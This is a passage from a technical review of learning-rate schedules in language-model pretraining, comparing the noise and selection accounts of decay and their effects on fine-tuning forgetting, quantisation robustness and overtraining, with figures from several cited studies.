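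A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits the noise explanation better than it fits their own theorem. They started runs with batches of 0.49 million tokens and quadrupled the batch size at different times. After the change, the loss curves all merged into one, however long the noisy phase had lasted. They acknowledge that their theory can't fully explain this. It is easy to explain on the toy river under SGD, where batch size affects the bouncing but not the speed, so after the same number of steps at the same learning rate, all the runs have reached the same y.

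Small batches therefore use data efficiently for most of the run. Growing the batch in stages to 7.8 million tokens used about a quarter of the data needed when training at that size throughout, and reached nearly the same final loss.

They also tested whether enlarging the batch could replace decaying the learning rate. After 10 billion tokens, one run cut the rate sixteenfold, another enlarged the batch sixteenfold, and a third cut the rate fourfold and enlarged the batch fourfold. The three loss curves were nearly identical, while a fourfold rate cut alone gave a different curve. The three matching runs all reduced η/B sixteenfold, so the result agrees with η/B scaling, which is surprising for AdamW. Under the square-root rule for Adam, a sixteenfold larger batch should act like a fourfold rate cut. The result would make sense if Adam's running estimate of the gradient's size hardly shrank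 when the batch grew, which could happen if noise did not dominate the gradient.

### Decay as noise reduction alone

If decay only removes noise, a convex problem with a single minimum should reproduce its benefits. Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, studied linear regression on fixed features, trained by one-pass SGD. The k-th feature has variance k^(−b), and its contribution to the target is proportional to k^(−a). A larger b makes the later features slower to learn, and a smaller a makes them more important. After T steps at a constant rate η with batch size B, the excess loss is roughly

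(ηT)^(−(a−1)/b) + ησ²/B,

up to constant factors, where σ² is the part of the target's variance that the model can't fit. The first term is what the model hasn't learned yet, and the second is noise. These correspond to the river and the bouncing.

Bordelon and Mori then solved for the schedule that gives the lowest loss at step T. The best schedule depends on whether a or b is larger. The table uses a = 3.5 and shows how much the excess loss shrinks when a run has 100 times as many steps.

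| b | Best schedule | Reduction with the best constant rate | Reduction with the best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Highest stable rate, then a late decay | 4.6 times | 10 times |
| 2 | Decay throughout, in proportion to (1 − t/T)³ | 13 times | 27 times |

With b = 5, the best schedule is essentially WSD without the warmup, and the decay takes up a smaller fraction of longer runs. Bordelon and Mori offer an alternative to the river-valley explanation, which is that slow features make it worth keeping the learning rate at its maximum for as long as possible. In the same model, keeping the rate at its maximum and increasing the batch size reaches the same loss as decaying the rate. So neither the success of WSD nor the equivalence between batch growth and decay requires SGD to select among minima.

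But in the paper's own tests, the language model didn't behave as the theory predicts for the regime where WSD is optimal. For a residual network on CIFAR-5M, the best peak learning rate under a decaying schedule barely changed with the length of the run, as the theory predicts when b is larger than a. For a 125-million-parameter GPT-style model trained with Adam, the best peak rate fell as runs became longer, which matches the case where the rate should decay throughout. WSD may still work well there, since many schedule shapes have the same scaling with T under the theory, but this version of the theory doesn't explain why WSD would beat cosine decay.

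A linear model also can't account for warmup. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues, 2026) searched over thousands of schedule shapes. The best schedule for linear regression had no warmup and a sharp decay at the end, while a small image classifier and an 8-million-parameter transformer both did best with a warmup and a gradual decay. Adding weight decay changed the best shape considerably. The runs were only 1,000 to 1,600 steps, chosen so that schedules would make a visible difference, and the best shapes could differ for longer runs.

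Warmup is probably needed because the curvature of the loss changes during training. Zhou and colleagues found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue of their language models was very high just after training began and then fell steeply, and that shortening the warmup to 16 steps caused spikes and plateaus in the loss. A fixed quadratic loss has constant curvature, so it has no such phase, and its curvature can't rise during a cooldown. But a loss can have changing curvature without having several solutions that different schedules could lead to. Belloni and colleagues found that the downhill direction at points along their runs nearly always led towards the final weights, as it would on a convex loss. This helps explain why Schaipp and colleagues had earlier found that the loss curves of large language models closely resemble a theoretical bound for SGD on convex problems.

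### Telling the two accounts apart

Under the noise-only account, two runs with the same sum of learning rates and the same final rate should reach about the same loss, because they have travelled equally far and noise makes them bounce around by the same amount. Their losses could differ if selection occurs, because the run that used higher rates may have drifted into a different part of the landscape.

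Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on GPT-2-small with constant rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, each followed by 3,000 steps in which the rate moved to 0.0006. The three loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against the sum of the learning rates. The lower rates did slightly better, the opposite of what would happen if selection by a high rate helped. They interpret the small gap as a sign that the valley narrows along the river, so that the drift towards flatter places, which they call an entropic force, slightly holds back a noisier run. They caution that their runs cover only early training and that the force could matter more later.

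But equal loss doesn't prove that two models are the same. A stronger test would train models under different schedules until they had the same pre-training loss, finish them all at the same low learning rate and batch size, and then compare their curvature and the functions they compute, and check for a loss barrier on the line between their weights. If decay only removes noise, the differences should be no larger than those between runs that differ only in data order. Larger differences, especially ones that persisted through further training at the low rate, would be evidence of selection that doesn't show up in the pre-training loss.

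## What does learning-rate decay change for fine-tuning and quantisation?

Developers change the weights of most language models before releasing them, and two models with the same pre-training loss can respond differently to the change. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller dataset, such as sample answers to instructions. Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight so that it fits in fewer bits. Either step can damage abilities the model learned in pre-training, and higher curvature makes the damage worse.

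### What a change in the weights costs

Let Δ be the change in the weights and H the Hessian of the pre-training loss before the change. After a long pre-training run the average gradient is small, so the pre-training loss rises by about

½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖²κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature along that direction. Forgetting is the usual name for this rise when fine-tuning causes it.

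Suppose a decayed model has a loss of 2.36 and a curvature of 0.5 in the direction of fine-tuning, while an undecayed model has a loss of 2.43 and a curvature of 0.2. Their pre-training losses then depend on how far fine-tuning moves the weights:

| Distance moved | Decayed model | Undecayed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.36 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.42 | 2.46 |
| 1 | 2.61 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 2.83 |

The decayed model performs better until the weights have moved a distance of about 0.68. Decay can therefore improve the base model and still harm the fine-tuned one, but only if fine-tuning moves the weights farther than that.

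Suppose quantisation rounds each weight to a grid with spacing q. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly, each has variance q²/12, and the expected rise in loss is q²Tr(H)/24. Removing one bit doubles q, which quadruples the damage. The damage from fine-tuning depends instead on the curvature in one direction, which can be low even when the trace is high.

The rescaling objection to sharpness is weaker here, because a weight change of fixed size raises the loss more in a sharper copy of the same network. The objection still partly applies to quantisation, since most methods scale the grid to the size of the weights.

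*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the quadratic estimate with the measured loss of 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. The estimate was usually too high, and it became less accurate with higher fine-tuning learning rates and more pre-training data, so it serves better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

### Leaving out the decay

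The simplest way to avoid the extra sharpness is to skip the decay. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, call this schedule warmup-stable-only (WSO). They pre-trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under WSO and under WSD, cosine and linear schedules that decayed to zero or a tenth of the peak rate. They then fine-tuned every model on the same sample answers, trying a wide range of learning rates for each. The final score averages results from tests of instruction following, truthfulness and general knowledge.

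| Model size | Pre-training loss, WSO | Pre-training loss, best decayed run | Score after fine-tuning, WSO | Score after fine-tuning, best decayed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.431 | 2.360 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| 8 billion | 2.119 | 1.992 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

WSO gave the worst pre-training loss at both model sizes but the best score after fine-tuning, leading by 0.3 and 1.1 points. Its lead was 0.7 points when the smaller model trained on 2 trillion tokens. With an added mid-training stage, keeping the learning rate constant through both stages gave leads of 0.8 to 1.4 points.

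The repeated pattern is more persuasive than any single gain, since the gains are small and reported without error bars. They are also uneven across tests. In the smaller model, the whole 0.3-point lead comes from the truthfulness test, and WSO did slightly worse than the best decayed run on general knowledge. The instruction-following test measures how often a judge model rates an answer above a reference model's, and the reference was itself a WSO model. Yano and colleagues used this test to choose the fine-tuning rate and also counted it in the final score.

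In the 1-billion-parameter models, sharpness, measured by the Hessian trace, ended about two to three times higher under the decayed schedules than under WSO. Across the schedules, sharpness and the score after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.71. That correlation comes from only seven models, one of them trained without decay, and seven unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time.

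Another possible explanation for WSO's advantage is that fine-tuning supplied the missing decay, since it used a cosine schedule that ended at zero. In river-valley terms, this later decay, on different data, could have removed the bouncing that WSO left in place. The best fine-tuning rate for the smaller WSO model was three times the best rate for its decayed counterparts. This could be because the WSO model started from a flatter point that tolerates larger steps, or because it still had more to gain from a decay. Fine-tuning all the models at a constant rate would help separate the two explanations.

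### Peak rate, decay length and SAM

Watts and colleagues varied the schedule more finely, in models with 20 to 150 million parameters. A model can avoid forgetting by learning less, so they compared the pre-training loss of models that had reached the same fine-tuning loss.

Higher peak learning rates reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model worse. The damage from 4-bit quantisation also kept shrinking up to the highest peak rate tested, which was ten times the best one for the base model. In a 60-million-parameter model trained with WSD on 192 billion tokens, decaying over the last 20% of training gave the lowest base loss, but decaying over the last 5%, the shortest decay tested, led to the least forgetting after fine-tuning.

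In the WSD runs the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak, so runs with higher peaks also finished at higher rates. The final rate could account for much of the difference in sharpness, so these results don't show that a high peak rate has a lasting effect of its own.

Training with SAM provides a check without changing the learning rate. With 60-million-parameter models, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 after AdamW training and by about 0.1 after SAM training. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same base loss, so SAM wasn't merely acting like a shorter pre-training run. SAM roughly doubles the computation per step, but using it only during the decay kept much of the benefit for about 10% more computation overall. Watts and colleagues measured curvature along the direction of fine-tuning and found that both SAM and higher peak rates lowered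 it.

They then tried SAM on OLMo-2-1B, an open model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They mid-trained two copies on 50 billion tokens with the same decaying learning rate, one using AdamW and the other SAM. After mid-training, the AdamW copy scored 43.2 on a set of ten benchmarks and the SAM copy scored 42.9. The SAM copy lost 31% and 22% less of its score than the AdamW copy after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets, and 35% less after fine-tuning on an instruction dataset. It forgot no less than the AdamW copy after fine-tuning on a music dataset.

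After 4-bit quantisation, the AdamW copy's score fell to 38.9 and the SAM copy's to 40.6. Watts and colleagues report this as 40% less damage to the SAM copy. About four-fifths of the gap between the quantised models comes from one benchmark of school mathematics problems, where the AdamW copy scored 21.6 and the SAM copy 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks, the SAM copy was ahead by only 0.4 points on average.

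### Quantisation error over a training run

The timing of quantisation damage also suggests that the schedule contributes to it. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantised hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the error from 4-bit quantisation rose early in training, stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, and then rose sharply when the rate decayed. In the OLMo 2 models, the error grew gradually during a slow cosine decay and jumped during the short, steep linear decay that followed, although the steep decay coincided with a switch to higher-quality data.

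Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues separated the effect of decay from that of training length by training a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and starting cooldowns at several points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. Quantisation error was similar after every cooldown. Kumar and colleagues had earlier concluded that quantisation does more damage to models trained on more data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated that analysis with cosine schedules, but under WSD the error grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in the 160-million-parameter model.

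Watts and colleagues' results may have the same confound. They found that quantisation hurt AdamW models much more after longer pre-training, but they had also lowered the peak learning rate for the longer runs. For the 60-million-parameter model, they used 0.001 at 12 billion tokens and 0.0003 at 192 billion.

Measurements of curvature fit these observations well. In the 160-million-parameter model, the Hessian trace was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during the cooldown, much as the quantisation error did. Quantisation moved the weights of models trained at higher learning rates further but increased their loss less, because the loss around them was flatter. However, the current learning rate isn't the only influence on quantisation error. One cosine run had both a lower quantisation error and a lower validation loss than the WSD runs it was compared with,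 even though its learning rate was lower for much of the final phase.

Averages of checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase did worse than cooled-down models at full precision, but better than all of those models after 3-bit quantisation. The quantisation result shows the difference between averaging and decay more clearly than the pre-training loss does. Averaging removes noise without moving the weights into a sharper region.

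### Overtraining

More pre-training can make the fine-tuned model worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, call this catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. They didn't see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

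The later OLMo-1B checkpoints also had lower learning rates, so decay could have caused the decline. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and decayed the learning rate to zero in every run. Models trained for longer still degraded more under random weight noise of a fixed size and under fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, so decay can't be the only cause.

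They proved that the effect can occur in a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the squared error by s². But if noise of variance γ² is later added to every weight, that feature adds about 2dγ²s to the expected error, where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, any feature weaker than 0.5 adds more error than it removes. A feature of strength 0.3, for example, lowers the error by 0.09 but adds 0.15 with the noise. Training in this model follows gradient flow, so the learning rate does not affect the result.

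Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute more of the problem to decay. They estimated sharpness by adding small random noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. In SmolLM3 and in Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model also trained with WSD, this estimate stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply during the decay. They also fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each, and forgetting jumped at the checkpoints where the decay began.

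Rofin and colleagues then tried to test directly whether decay raises sharpness. Starting from a late SmolLM3 checkpoint, they trained one copy for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate and another with a linear decay to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness was similar in the two runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suggest that the run was too short or that the different training data had disturbed it, and they don't claim to have proved causation. The cooldowns of the 160-million-parameter model are better evidence that decay raises sharpness, but they don't test whether sharpness causes the forgetting.

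The two accounts of overtraining can both be right. Quantisation error hardly depended on training length in the 160-million-parameter model, but its longest run used only about 625 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues trained their 30-million-parameter model on up to about 4,300 tokens per parameter, and many of the features it was still learning by then may have been weak.

### Why a low fine-tuning rate preserves more

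Although a low learning rate at the end of pre-training makes a model more fragile, a low rate during fine-tuning helps preserve its existing abilities. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters at several rates and compared them at equal training loss on the new data. Models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their scores on general benchmarks, and their internal representations had rotated less from those of the base model.

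To find out why, they examined the points along individual fine-tuning steps. Representations changed roughly in proportion to the step's length, while the improvement in loss levelled off and could reverse. The same happens on a quadratic loss. With slope g and curvature λ, a step of length ηg lowers the loss by ηg²(1 − ηλ/2), so the movement per unit of improvement is 1/(g(1 − ηλ/2)). This is 1.1/g when ηλ = 0.2 and 4/g when ηλ = 1.5, so the larger step moves the weights 3.6 times as far for the same improvement. If the extra movement adds up over many steps instead of cancelling, the model ends further from where it began.

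The bracket depends on η and λ only through their product, so a sharper starting point has the same effect as a higher fine-tuning rate. Rofin and colleagues saw this when they held the rate fixed and started from later, sharper checkpoints. This dependence also suggests that fine-tuning a decayed model at a lower rate could compensate for its sharpness.

Springer and colleagues found that a learning rate low enough to prevent forgetting sometimes left the model worse at the new task. When they chose the best rate for the new task, pre-training loss still eventually worsened as pre-training got longer on four of the six datasets. Rofin and colleagues compared models by training loss on the new data, so their results don't show which rate gives the best balance on unseen examples.

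### Other causes and current practice

Later work finds that the learning-rate schedule is not the only pre-training choice that affects how well a model fine-tunes. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pre-trained nine versions of OLMo-2-1B with three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned each on six reasoning datasets. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay gave better results after fine-tuning. The study also confirmed that the best base model is not always the best one to fine-tune.

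*Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) describes a case where learning-rate decay can explain very little. It gives a new embedding table, the list of vectors that represent tokens, to each of several OLMo 2 checkpoints from a stretch of pre-training in which the learning rate fell by less than 4%. Later checkpoints still adapted less well within a fixed training budget. The original embedding table was exempt from weight decay and kept growing, so a given learning rate produced a smaller relative step for a table of that size. The remedy is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the table's size. This result concerns difficulty in learning something new, whereas most of the sharpness results concern the loss of old abilities.

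Decay still matters to anyone who uses the base model directly or changes it only slightly. Before fine-tuning, the WSO models of Yano and colleagues scored 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best decayed ones on standard benchmarks. The fine-tuning experiments cover only supervised training on example text. They don't include reinforcement learning, which often follows supervised fine-tuning and trains a model on scores given to its own answers.

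Recent projects still decay the learning rate to zero. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) does so in all its pre-training runs, which range from 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that long WSD decays beat cosine decay on both loss and benchmarks in a test run of about 2 trillion tokens. To produce a finished model, the project's engineers copy the constant-rate run and decay the learning rate only in the copy, while the original continues. A project that works this way already has a decayed and an undecayed model with the same history, and could fine-tune both before deciding which to release.
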